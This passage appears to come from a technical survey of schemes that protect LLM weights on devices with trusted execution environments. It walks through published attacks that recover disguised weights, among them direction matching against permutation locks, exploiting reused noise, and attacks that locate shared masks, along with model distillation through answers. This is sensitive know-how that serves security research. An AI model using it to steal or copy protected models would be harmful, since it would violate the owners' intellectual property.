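Suppose the owner puts the private arrows in the order C, A, B, and also doubles C, halves A and triples B. The device then holds (−4.2, 3.8), (1.55, 0.45) and (3.3, 9.0). These numbers look very different from the public ones, but the arrows still point at 138°, 16° and 70°. The nearest public directions are 135° (C), 18° (A) and 72° (B), so an attacker can recover the order.

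Two of three arrows on a flat page could easily point the same way by chance. Real weight vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in that many dimensions unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Wang and colleagues compared private and public vectors in three models fine-tuned on four data sets. Their averages, converted to angles, were about 2° between a private vector and its own public original, 78° between it and the nearest wrong public vector, and almost exactly 90° between it and a public vector picked at random.

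A wider model should, if anything, make the matching easier, even though it has more possible orders, which is the basis of the counting argument. Unrelated vectors tend to be closer to perpendicular in a wider model, so the right match stands out more clearly.

An owner can't easily avoid the problem by training the private model to be less like the public one, because the private model's quality comes largely from what it inherited. TSQP, one of the schemes in the study, trains the private weights to differ from the public ones, but it can't make them very different without losing accuracy, and it did only slightly better than the other schemes.

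### What the matching attack recovered

Wang and colleagues tested their attack, ArrowMatch, on BERT, two sizes of GPT-2, and ViT (an image classifier built from transformer layers), using seven text and image data sets. The attacker had the public model and less than 1% of the task's training data. The attacker first used direction to work out the order, then fine-tuned the result, which also corrected any lengths that the lock had changed.

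In the tests for which they report recovery rates, the attacker put at least 99.98% of the vectors back in the right place, and for BERT and the smaller GPT-2 the figure was 100%. Averaged over all the schemes, his accuracy was 1.67 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. The individual scores for TransLinkGuard give these averages over 12 tests:

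| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unprotected private weights | 90.1% |
| TransLinkGuard's weights, after matching | 89.1% |
| No private weights (black-box) | 55.5% |
| TransLinkGuard's weights, still shuffled | 39.5% |

The bottom row shows the results of the standard test that both lock papers rely on, which TransLinkGuard passes easily. The second row uses the same lock, models and small amount of data, but the attacker takes one extra step before training. With that step, the attacker recovers about 97% of the gap between the baseline and no protection. On the largest model, GPT2-XL, the attacker scores 94.95%, the same as with no lock.

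The baseline may be a little low, since the black-box attacker with the smaller GPT-2 scored only 48.85% on SST-2, but a higher baseline wouldn't change how closely the second row of the table follows the first.

Wang and colleagues attacked five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet). They included CoreGuard in their comparison of nine schemes but did not test it, on the grounds that it disguises weights in the same way as TransLinkGuard. That classification is reasonable, but CoreGuard's design gives some reason to expect it to do worse. In LLaMA3-8B, the 16 locked layers contain 112 weight matrices, and all of them use the same secret order for the features that pass between blocks. An attacker who was unsure about a position in one matrix could therefore check it in the others. The first half of the model is also readable in its normal order, so the attacker would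 have little trouble telling which public model the owner had started from.

The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, well below the 8 billion in CoreGuard's main example, but a larger model would probably not make the lock secure. Zhou and colleagues built a separate attack, Collapse, that exploits the same weakness. They report that it extracts close copies of models protected by earlier disguises, though their language models also had no more than 1.5 billion parameters.

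Customising a model with LoRA adapters didn't help the owner either. When Wang and colleagues tested this, the attacker reached 1.70 times the baseline against TransLinkGuard, compared with 1.75 times with no protection.

### Why designers are tempted to reuse noise

Direction matching needs a public model, but Saini and colleagues found a way to recover the secret permutation without one if the TEE uses a shortcut to generate its noise.

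Using a fresh pad is slow because computing the effect that the TEE later subtracts takes a multiplication by a large weight matrix. A designer can avoid most of this work by preparing a small set of noise vectors and their effects in advance. For each query, the TEE mixes the stored vectors in random proportions to make a new-looking pad, and mixes their effects in the same proportions to get the matching correction. Both steps take very little arithmetic.

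Saini and colleagues timed both methods for LLaMA-3 8B, on a server with Intel SGX:

| | Fresh noise | Ten stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Time per layer for each token | Over 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Output with eight requests at once | 0.5 tokens/s | 18.6 tokens/s |

Fresh noise was 37 to 55 times slower overall. Researchers usually quote about the same slowdown for running the whole model in a TEE, so there would be little reason to use a lock that slowed every layer this much. The code ran on a single processor thread, and better software would narrow the gap, but designers still have a clear incentive to avoid using fresh noise at every layer.

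### What the stored noise gives away

Suppose the TEE stores only one noise vector, (4, −3, 6), and multiplies it by a random number each time. The pads might be (8, −6, 12), then (−4, 3, −6), then (2, −1.5, 3), which all lie on one line through the origin. The secret reordering turns this line into another line, which an attacker can find from the TEE's outputs. The attacker can then remove the noise by discarding the part of each output that lies along this second line. What is left of the features depends only on the features and the secret order.

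With ten stored vectors, the noise covers ten directions instead of one. In LLaMA-3 8B, the features at this point have 14,336 dimensions, which leaves the other 14,326 directions exposed.

Saini and colleagues' attacker can feed inputs of his choice to the TEE and watch what comes out. His success changed abruptly. If he had seen too few samples to pin down all the noise directions, he learned nothing useful, and once he had seen enough he recovered the order every time. These are the times for a single layer:

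| Model | Numbers in the secret order | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

TransLinkGuard uses different orders at each join between layers, so an attacker would have to repeat this 31 times for LLaMA-3 8B. That would take a little over three hours, plus some time to recover the smaller order that each join also hides. The rebuilt model scored 82.34% on GSM8k, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected model.

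Mixing only a random selection of the stored vectors each time didn't stop the attack. Storing more vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer, and the TEE's memory limits how many can be stored. Saini and colleagues calculate that a TEE with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 vectors per layer for LLaMA-3 8B.

Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard, and the reused noise was their addition. The TransLinkGuard paper requires a random pad and says that the owner, or the TEE itself, can work out its effect ahead of time. It doesn't propose recombining a small set of pads, but it also doesn't explain how a phone would get enough fresh ones. The attack therefore breaks a likely shortcut, but not the design as published. It also depends on the TEE accepting some very odd inputs. A system could watch for these and end the session. Saini and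 colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this defence, and they regard it as a way to slow the attack, since the flaw would remain.

### Can CoreGuard afford fresh noise?

CoreGuard authorises once per pass, whereas TransLinkGuard authorises 31 times per pass on LLaMA3-8B, which changes the calculation considerably. Saini and colleagues didn't test CoreGuard, but their measurements allow an estimate for it.

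At 70 milliseconds per token, a CoreGuard device that made its pads on the spot could write at most about 14 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. TransLinkGuard would write about one token every two seconds. Reading a prompt takes longer. The 128-token test took an extra 183 seconds, which is nearly six seconds per authorisation when divided by the model's 32 layers. That delay would annoy anyone waiting for an answer, although a faster TEE could cut it to a fraction of a second, judging by the estimate from FlexServe's phone-type processor.

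Preparing pads for 10,000 tokens while the device is idle would take about 12 minutes with CoreGuard and six hours with TransLinkGuard. The TEE could encrypt the pads' effects and store them in ordinary storage, and it could regenerate the pads themselves from a short secret number.

Fresh noise therefore seems practical for CoreGuard, but only barely practical for TransLinkGuard. However, nobody has built and timed such a system, and many TEEs would have to load the weight matrix in pieces.

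Using the saved memory to store more noise vectors would not be a safe compromise. With only one layer to cover, a 128 MB TEE could hold about 1,800 noise vectors instead of 56 per layer, but that is still only an eighth of the 14,336 directions. A mistake here would also do more harm to a CoreGuard owner, because an attacker might unlock the whole model in minutes, compared with hours under TransLinkGuard.

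### What each attack needs

| Approach | Public checkpoint | Chosen inputs to the TEE | Reused noise | Result against a permutation lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stand-in | No | No | No | Close to the black-box baseline |
| Matching directions | Yes | No | No | Close to no protection |
| Exploiting stored noise | No | Yes | Yes | An exact copy, in simulation |

The two successful attacks exploit different mistakes by the owner, and fixing one mistake does not stop the attack that relies on the other. Fresh noise does not prevent direction matching, which uses only the weights and doesn't require running the model. A model trained from scratch has no public relative to match, but an attacker can still recover its secret permutation if the TEE reuses its noise.

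Companies usually get a private model by fine-tuning an open one, which is much cheaper than the alternative. The evidence against using a plain permutation lock on such a model is very strong. Two groups have broken disguises of this kind with similar methods, and an attacker can download the required public model for free.

CoreGuard is aimed at a different customer. Its examples are BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained from scratch, and Med-PaLM 2, which Google built on a model whose weights it has never released. If fresh noise were also added, neither attack would work on a model like these. Wang and colleagues say that simple disguises "may also be viable" when no public version exists, and the caution of "may" seems right. The support for the lock in that case comes from the counting argument, the failure of trained stand-ins, and a theoretical argument in the CoreGuard paper based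 on a hard problem called learning with errors.

The published tests don't rule out two possible ways of recovering the permutation. CoreGuard's TEE outputs its final features without noise and in the same secret order every time, and the experiments on shuffled intermediate results suggest that exact numbers can reveal a lot. An attacker might also be able to use the readable half of a CoreGuard model as a reference for the locked half.

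The lack of a public checkpoint may also be temporary. Companies sometimes release older models, and weights sometimes leak. A thief who has kept a copy of the locked weights can match them against the base model once it becomes available.

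## Do stronger disguises of the weights hold?

Permuting and scaling a model's weight vectors doesn't change their directions, so an attacker can use the directions to match them to a public model. The natural fix is a disguise that changes the directions too. Researchers published several such disguises in 2024 and 2025, but two attacks from August and September 2026 broke the best-known ones.

### A mask shared by every column: ArrowCloak

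Wang and colleagues, who built the direction-matching attack, proposed a repair called ArrowCloak in the same paper. The owner first adds up the columns of a weight matrix in secret proportions $k_j$ to make a mask vector $v$. Each column $w_i$ then gets its own secret scale $p_i$ and its own secret amount $q_i$ of the mask:

$$
v = \sum_j k_j w_j, \qquad \bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v
$$

Finally, the owner puts the columns in a secret order. With the scales in a diagonal matrix $D$ and the amounts in a list $q$, the device holds

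$$
\widetilde{W} = (WD + vq^T)\,\Pi
$$

Here is a small example with three columns, leaving out the scaling and the reordering. The proportions are all 1, so the mask is the sum of the columns, (0, 0, 6):

| Column | Private weights | Amount of mask | Weights on the device | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 1) | 2 | (3, 1, 13) | 59° |
| B | (−1, 2, 3) | −1 | (−1, 2, −3) | 107° |
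| C | (−2, −3, 2) | 3 | (−2, −3, 20) | 51° |

For the input (2, 1, 1), column A should give 8, but the GPU gets 20. The trusted execution environment (TEE) multiplies the input by the mask, which gives 6, and subtracts twice that to get 8. For column B the GPU gets −3, and the TEE adds 6 to get the right answer, 3. The TEE does only one multiplication by the mask, however many columns there are, because every column uses the same mask. This is why ArrowCloak is cheap. In symbols, if the GPU returns $Y = X\widetilde{W}$, the TEE computes

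$$
XW = \left(Y\Pi^{-1} - (Xv)\,q^T\right)D^{-1}
$$

The mask worked well against the matching attack. After ArrowCloak, a private vector was on average about 84° from its public original, compared with about 2° under the older disguises. The attacker's accuracy was 1.10 times the black-box baseline, down from 1.65 times under the best older scheme. The ratio stayed near 1.10 even when Wang and colleagues gave the attacker half the training data.

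They also timed several schemes on a machine with Intel SGX. These are the times in milliseconds for one input:

| Scheme | ViT | GPT-2 | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom (weights readable) | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

ArrowCloak took about 50% longer than Slalom, which does the same offloading without hiding the weights. The GPU accounted for only 16% of ArrowCloak's running time, while undoing the disguise took 41%. ArrowCloak's speed advantage over running the whole model in the TEE grew with model size, from 2.4 times faster for ViT to 3.6 times faster for GPT2-XL.

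### LoRO, TSQP and GroupCover

LoRO adds a different kind of mask. A mask that changes every weight independently would need as much secure memory as the model, which Xiong and colleagues put at several gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model. LoRO instead multiplies two thin matrices, $A$ and $B^T$, to produce a full-sized mask:

$$
\widetilde{W} = W + AB^T, \qquad XW = X\widetilde{W} - (XA)B^T
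$$

LoRO's mask changes practically every weight, but it is a low-rank matrix, meaning that all its columns are combinations of a few directions. It is the product of two factors that, like the patterns LoREnc withholds, take up a tiny fraction of the space of the full matrix. The TEE can remove the mask with two multiplications by thin matrices. LoRO also reuses a few sets of factors across all the layers, which reduces the secure memory to tens of megabytes.

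Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO takes 1.49 times as long as the baseline, without loss of accuracy. This isn't directly comparable with ArrowCloak's similar-looking overhead, which is relative to Slalom, a scheme already much slower than an unprotected GPU. They also tested LoRO against an attack they had devised, which uses a public model to undo permutations, scalings and masks on a few weights. The attack did no better than black-box access. As with ArrowCloak, the test used an attack designed for older schemes.

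In TSQP, the owner trains the private weights to look unlike the public ones and then scales them, so at run time the TEE only has to multiply the results by a scale factor. This added just 1% to Slalom's time, but the training run takes more compute.

GroupCover (2024) sorts the weight vectors into groups and mixes the vectors within each group by matrix multiplication. This hides their directions, but the TEE needs another matrix multiplication to separate the results. With four groups, the TEE would do roughly a quarter of the arithmetic it was meant to offload, and Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their attack tests because of this overhead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a public model may help an attacker guess which vectors belong together, because GroupCover groups vectors by the distances between them and fine-tuning changes those distances only a little.

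### The appeal to learning with errors

The papers on ArrowCloak and CoreGuard both support their security claims with learning with errors (LWE), a mathematical problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on. It asks for a secret that someone has hidden in a set of slightly wrong equations:

$$
B = A^T S + E \pmod{q}
$$

$A$ and $B$ are public, $S$ is secret, and $E$ is a small random error. "Mod $q$" means that the numbers wrap around after $q - 1$, as in a true one-time pad.

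Suppose the secret is 7. Someone multiplies it by 60 and adds an error of 2, which gives 422. Anyone who knows the 60 can divide 422 by it, get 7.03 and round to 7. But if the numbers wrap around at 97, the published result is 34 instead of 422, and dividing by 60 gives 0.57, which doesn't reveal the 7. With one unknown, an attacker could still try all 97 possibilities. Real uses of LWE have hundreds of unknowns, and nobody has found an efficient way to recover them.

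To connect ArrowCloak to LWE, Wang and colleagues start from an equation that is true of any fine-tuned model:

$$
W_{\text{public}} = \widetilde{W}\,S + (W_{\text{public}} - W)
$$

Here $S$ is the secret transformation that undoes the disguise. The public weights correspond to $B$, the disguised weights to $A$, and the changes made by fine-tuning to the error. The paper rounds everything to whole numbers and concludes that recovering the weights is an LWE problem and therefore hard.

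Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, audited this argument and found that it fails in three ways.

**The reduction runs in the wrong direction.** To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, one has to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Writing ArrowCloak in the form of LWE shows only that anyone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak. By the same reasoning, sorting a list of numbers, which is easy, would be as hard as the notoriously difficult travelling salesman problem, because we can treat the numbers as towns along a straight road and ask for the shortest route through them.

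**The equation no longer holds once the matrices are scaled.** The argument multiplies each matrix by a large constant before rounding. Suppose the constant is 100. The true product 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 should become 20, but multiplying the rounded numbers gives 50 × 40 = 2,000. Wrapping the numbers around doesn't correct this. A designer could add a rescaling step, but the published argument has none.

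**ArrowCloak's numbers don't have the distributions that standard LWE requires.** In standard LWE, $A$ is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, the disguised weights and the supposed errors both depend on the same private weights. Wang and colleagues had checked only that the errors follow a bell curve and are spread widely enough. Every layer that Liu and colleagues tested passed the spread check, but this is weak evidence because a larger constant before rounding automatically widens the spread. After rounding, all 73 layers of a BERT model passed the bell-curve check, but only one of 48 layers in an image classifier did, and none of the 128 layers in either of two image generators.

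A failed proof doesn't mean that a disguise is breakable, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They therefore attacked ArrowCloak directly.

### The same objections applied to CoreGuard

Li and colleagues give a learning with errors (LWE) argument for CoreGuard in an appendix to their paper, but the argument omits the modulus. Liu and colleagues did not audit this argument, so what follows is inferred from their objections and is not a published finding.

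Dropping the modulus is serious because the wrap-around stopped simple division from working in the example. Liu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Bootle and colleagues showing that the whole-number version of LWE without a modulus can be solved efficiently under mild conditions. Least squares, a standard statistical method, is enough because it finds the secret that best fits all the noisy equations together.

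The direction of the reduction is also a problem. A valid proof would have to turn any LWE problem, whose secret can contain many different numbers, into a search for CoreGuard's secret, which is a permutation. It is hard to see how rewriting CoreGuard's own equations could do that.

The objection about arithmetic applies to CoreGuard in a different form, because CoreGuard adds its pad by ordinary addition, without wrapping. Its distributions fit LWE somewhat better than ArrowCloak's do. CoreGuard's features depend on the text and are far from uniformly random, but the TEE draws its noise independently, which is closer to what LWE requires than the changes made by fine-tuning.

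CoreGuard therefore can't rely on the hardness of LWE for its security. Its permutation may still be hard to recover in practice, depending partly on the size of the noise and how much an attacker can observe. But for a model with no public relative, the only remaining reasons to trust the lock are the counting argument and the failure of trained stand-ins.

### What the shared mask gives away

The small example shows ArrowCloak's weakness. The mask, (0, 0, 6), changes only the third number in each column, so someone could still tell A, B and C apart by their first two numbers.

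In a real matrix the mask points in a slanting direction instead of along one position, but it is still only one direction out of hundreds. It also stands out, because the masked weight vectors all contain some amount of the same vector, while ordinary ones point in many directions. In the three classifiers where Liu and colleagues measured this, a standard analysis of the disguised weights located the mask's direction to within 0.032° in every layer. When that direction is ignored, the disguised weights again resemble those of the public model.

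Their attack, ArrowRevelio, needs the public model and the disguised weights. It doesn't use any training data or put any questions to the protected model, and it took under 12 seconds on a BERT model. Across six combinations of model and task, it correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the weight vectors. These are the results for the four with a standard accuracy measure:

| Model and task | Vectors matched | Original score | Recovered model's score | Agreement between the two |
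|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The first three scores are accuracies, and the last measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one. The other two tests used image generators, where the copies were less exact. The recovered version of a model that draws emoji kept the main subject of each picture but changed accessories and background patterns.

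The BERT result also bears on the LWE argument, because all of BERT's layers had passed both checks on the errors and the attacker still matched every vector. Liu and colleagues then built an image classifier with artificial errors drawn from a bell curve, and the attack matched 99.91% of its vectors.

None of these models is close to the size of LLaMA3-8B. The paper's theory suggests that wider models are more vulnerable, because the mask stands out more clearly from the rest of the matrix. However, the attacker needs the public model that the protected one was fine-tuned from. When the attacker used an independently trained GPT-2 instead, only 0.09% of the vectors matched and the copy was about as accurate as a coin toss. Like direction matching, this attack threatens fine-tuned models but not those trained from scratch.

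### More masks, and what they cost

If one shared direction is too few, an owner could use more. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT, whose weight vectors have 768 dimensions:

| Mask directions | Vectors matched | Agreement with the original | Arithmetic to undo the mask, relative to full TEE execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
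| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Even with 512 directions masked, the attacker could tell almost every vector apart using the remaining 256. But he couldn't separate the private weights from the mask within the masked directions, so his copy got steadily worse as more directions were masked. SST-2 has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing.

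At that point, however, removing the mask takes as much arithmetic as running all the protected multiplications inside the TEE, so the owner might as well run them there. The intermediate settings may also protect less than they appear to, because this attacker had no training data. An attacker with a few hundred examples could fine-tune the damaged copy and would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

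The table illustrates a general trade-off between how well a mask hides the weights and how much computation the TEE has to do. A dense mask of independent random numbers would hide the weights very well, but working out its effect on each input takes as much computation as the original multiplication. To reduce the TEE's work, a designer has to use a mask that follows a pattern, such as one repeated direction or a small number of non-zero entries, and an attacker can look for that pattern.

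A short secret can be strong, since ordinary encryption protects huge files with a 128-bit key. But a disguise for weights has to stay in place during a matrix multiplication and then be removable with little computation, which leaves designers with far fewer options. None of these papers proves that every such disguise must fail, but the published ones have used a small number of similar patterns.

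### Four ingredients and their combinations

Zhou and colleagues made this point systematically. They found that the weight disguises in seven published schemes use only four ingredients, which they call primitives:

| Primitive | What it does to the weights | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask, $S$ | Changes a small share of the individual weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask, $L$ | Adds combinations of a few directions | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
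| Scaling, $D$ | Multiplies each column by a number | SOTER, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| Permutation, $\Pi$ | Reorders the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

A designer might hope to make a much stronger disguise by applying these many times in a complicated sequence. Zhou and colleagues proved that every efficient combination reduces to a single form:

$$
\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi
$$

The proof depends on how the steps combine. Two permutations in a row make another permutation, and two scalings make another scaling. Permuting and then scaling gives the same result as scaling by suitably rearranged numbers and then permuting. The sum of a few low-rank masks is also low-rank, and the same is true of sparse masks. An owner who applies twenty steps therefore gets the same kind of disguise, though the masks can be larger.

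All four primitives leave much of the private weights intact. Permutation and scaling preserve each column's direction. A sparse mask leaves most entries as they were, and a low-rank mask leaves most directions untouched. Collapse, the attack that Zhou and colleagues built on these facts, uses a public model and less than 1% of the task's training data. These are the averages over ten tests on four models:

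| Disguise | Fine-tuning the disguised weights | Collapse | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% | 98% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% | 98% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% | 98% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% | 97% |
| All four primitives together | 39.7% | 90.0% | 96% |

The attacker's accuracy was 62.5% in the black-box baseline and 91.1% with unprotected weights. Against every disguise, the attacker recovered nearly all of that difference. Combining all four primitives reduced the attacker's accuracy by less than one point compared with using one. The tests applied each scheme's disguise to the weights without rebuilding the complete published system, but that hardly matters given how little protection the disguises provided.

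Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often can make theft easier, contrary to standard security advice. ArrowCloak's designers suggest changing the secrets periodically, as one would change a password, and LoRO changes its masks too. But the private weights underneath stay the same, so each change gives the device's owner another version of them under a different disguise. Comparing the versions helps to separate what changes from what doesn't. In the experiments, the sparse mask stayed fixed while the other secrets changed. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attack could work if the sparse mask changed as well, but they don't report testing it.

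### An extension without an adapted attack

Zhou and colleagues also propose a fix, an extended disguise that makes each exposed column a blend of two private columns, so that no column keeps its original direction. It blends the rows in a similar way. The blending matrices and their inverses contain mostly zeros, so undoing the blending takes little computation.

Against this disguise, Collapse averaged 62.2%, the same as the black-box baseline, but individual results varied. The attacker scored 67% for the smaller of two Qwen models on SST-2, where the baseline was 51%, and 53% for ViT, where the baseline was 68%.

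The test used Collapse without adapting it to handle blended columns. ArrowCloak had similarly good results in 2025, when its designers tested it against an attack that searched for unmasked directions, but it failed a year later against an attack that searched for the mask. Zhou and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the extension and leave adapted attacks to future work.

Their timings also show that a "lightweight" method can still be slow. On their prototype, one BERT block took 903 milliseconds with the extension and 923 with ArrowCloak. Only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of that was GPU time. Nearly all the rest was spent transferring data and disguising and recovering it inside the TEE. The prototype ran Python code and passed data through network-style connections, so a commercial version should be much faster.

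### SLIM, MirageNet and MOSAIC

Other groups published new designs in 2026, with very different kinds of evidence. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, mixes weight vectors in small blocks and combines this with repeated random permutations. As in CoreGuard, the disguised results pass directly from one layer to the next, so the model seldom needs the TEE. The mixing uses Householder matrices, which reflect vectors. A reflection takes little computation to undo because repeating it restores the original, but it is also highly regular, since a single direction determines it. The paper's abstract reports speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier disguises and claims robust security, but gives no figure for an attacker's accuracy.

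*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image classifiers built from convolutions, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across a picture. It subtracts a secret combination of shared kernels from each real kernel, adds decoys and shuffles the result. In the paper's tests, the attacker's accuracy was 0.56 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover and 2.60 times with no protection. The classifiers ran at about 71% of the baseline speed, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

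These figures deserve caution. A ratio of 0.56 is no safer than 1, as with LoRO's 0.94. The efficient version of the method also subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, which looks like the kind of shared component that made ArrowCloak vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks based on similarity and on spotting decoys, but not one that targets a shared mask. They leave the attention blocks of language models for future work. The paper seems to be an unfinished draft, because its abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead followed by a note to replace that figure with the real value.

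Chiang and colleagues released MOSAIC, which is meant for servers, in July 2026. A trusted GPU hands the model's linear operations to untrusted GPUs, with the weights masked. They also independently identified a flaw in ArrowCloak's LWE argument, observing that an outsider could tell real fine-tuning changes from the fresh random errors that LWE requires.

The outside evidence on MOSAIC covers its speed, not its resistance to theft. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports a test of MOSAIC's code on one trusted and three untrusted Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre GPUs. MOSAIC needed three untrusted GPUs because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. For each token, the untrusted GPUs worked for 479 milliseconds and the trusted one for 43. Maverick generated text 10 to 12 times faster, but its timings excluded the time spent preparing masks, which MOSAIC's included. Unlike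 Maverick, MOSAIC also adds some noise to the model's outputs. A system that needs 290 GB of GPU memory can't protect a model on a phone, however strong its masks are.

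## What can be taken or misused even when the lock holds?

Even if nobody breaks the lock, the model has to give authorised users good answers, and someone can train another model on those answers. An authorised user can also share their access, or ask for things the owner would never have agreed to. A lock with no flaw of its own still fails if its trusted execution environment (TEE) leaks the secret.

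### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns to imitate another, called the teacher. Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *DistilLock*, a proposal for controlling who can do this on a device, write the standard training objective as

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \alpha\, \text{CE}(y, q_S) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q_T^{(\tau)}, q_S^{(\tau)}\big)
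$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and $q_S$ and $q_T$ are the scores that the student and the teacher give to every possible answer. The first term penalises the student for missing the right answer, and the second for spreading its probabilities differently from the teacher. The temperature $\tau$ evens out the scores so that unlikely answers count for more, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms.

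The second term lets the student learn more from the teacher than it could from correct answers alone. When asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher model might write only "Canberra", but its scores might also rank Sydney second and Paris far lower, and the student learns from those scores as well as the answer.

A company that runs its model on a server can withhold the scores the model gives each possible next token. Under CoreGuard, the GPU computes these scores in their normal order, where the device's owner can read them. An authorised user of a locked model can therefore get more than black-box access to a server would give. The model's owner could move this last step into the trusted execution environment (TEE), but for LLaMA3-8B the TEE would then have to handle a matrix of over 500 million weights.

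Distillation of hosted models already happens on a large scale. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which the operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce normally hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption.

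A phone that writes 10 tokens per second would take about ten years to produce 16 million answers, if the average answer has 200 tokens. But a hundred phones would need only about five weeks, and one phone could write a thousand answers in less than six hours.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, tested what an attacker can do with a thousand questions. They grouped a large pool of instructions by meaning and had a strong language model write representative questions for each group. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student model on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those questions. The student's answers scored 84.4% on BERT-F1, a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 78.0% when the questions came directly from the original pool.

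That result is weaker evidence of a nearly complete copy than it sounds, because the scale is narrow. The teacher scored 84.5%, and a Qwen model of the student's size scored 81.2% without any distillation. The test also measures whether the answers resemble reference texts, not whether they are right. The result is fair evidence that well-chosen questions work better for distillation than ordinary ones, but it only weakly supports the claim that a thousand of them can transfer a model's abilities.

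Companies that host their models can defend them against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, tell providers to watch for unusual patterns of use and to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Another defence is to rewrite the reasoning that a model shows before its answer. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting made the output much less useful for training, without making the answers worse. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes showing the original reasoning to authorised users and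 an edited version to everyone else.

Little of this helps a model's owner when the model runs on an offline phone, where nobody counts the questions and the phone's owner can read the model's output before any software outside the TEE edits it. The distiller may also be an authorised user, who would get the unedited reasoning anyway.

### Combining the answers with readable weights

An attacker's job is much easier if they can both query a model and read most of its weights. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation for companies that run a vendor's model on their own machines. The vendor hides a few layers in secure hardware and leaves the rest readable so that customers can fine-tune them.

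The attacker fills the hidden layers with random numbers. He then asks the working model some 51,000 varied questions and trains his copy on the answers. Huang and colleagues divide the copy's score by the original's, and average this ratio over 16 benchmarks:

| Model | Last layer hidden | First layer or layers hidden | Whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
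| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding only the last layer, as DarkneTZ does, let the attacker copy most of the model. Hiding the first layer worked about as well as hiding the whole model. The comparison is fair for the two seven-billion-parameter models because both schemes hid one layer. For Llama2-70B and Phi-2, the middle column is for hiding two layers.

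A ratio of 25% overstates how much of the model's ability the copy kept, because much of it comes from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. With the first layer hidden, the copy of Llama2-7B scored zero on both school mathematics and programming, but with the last layer hidden it reached 79% of the original's score on mathematics and 91% on programming. Increasing the data from 51,000 to 500,000 questions raised the average ratio only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer was hidden, compared with a rise from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden.

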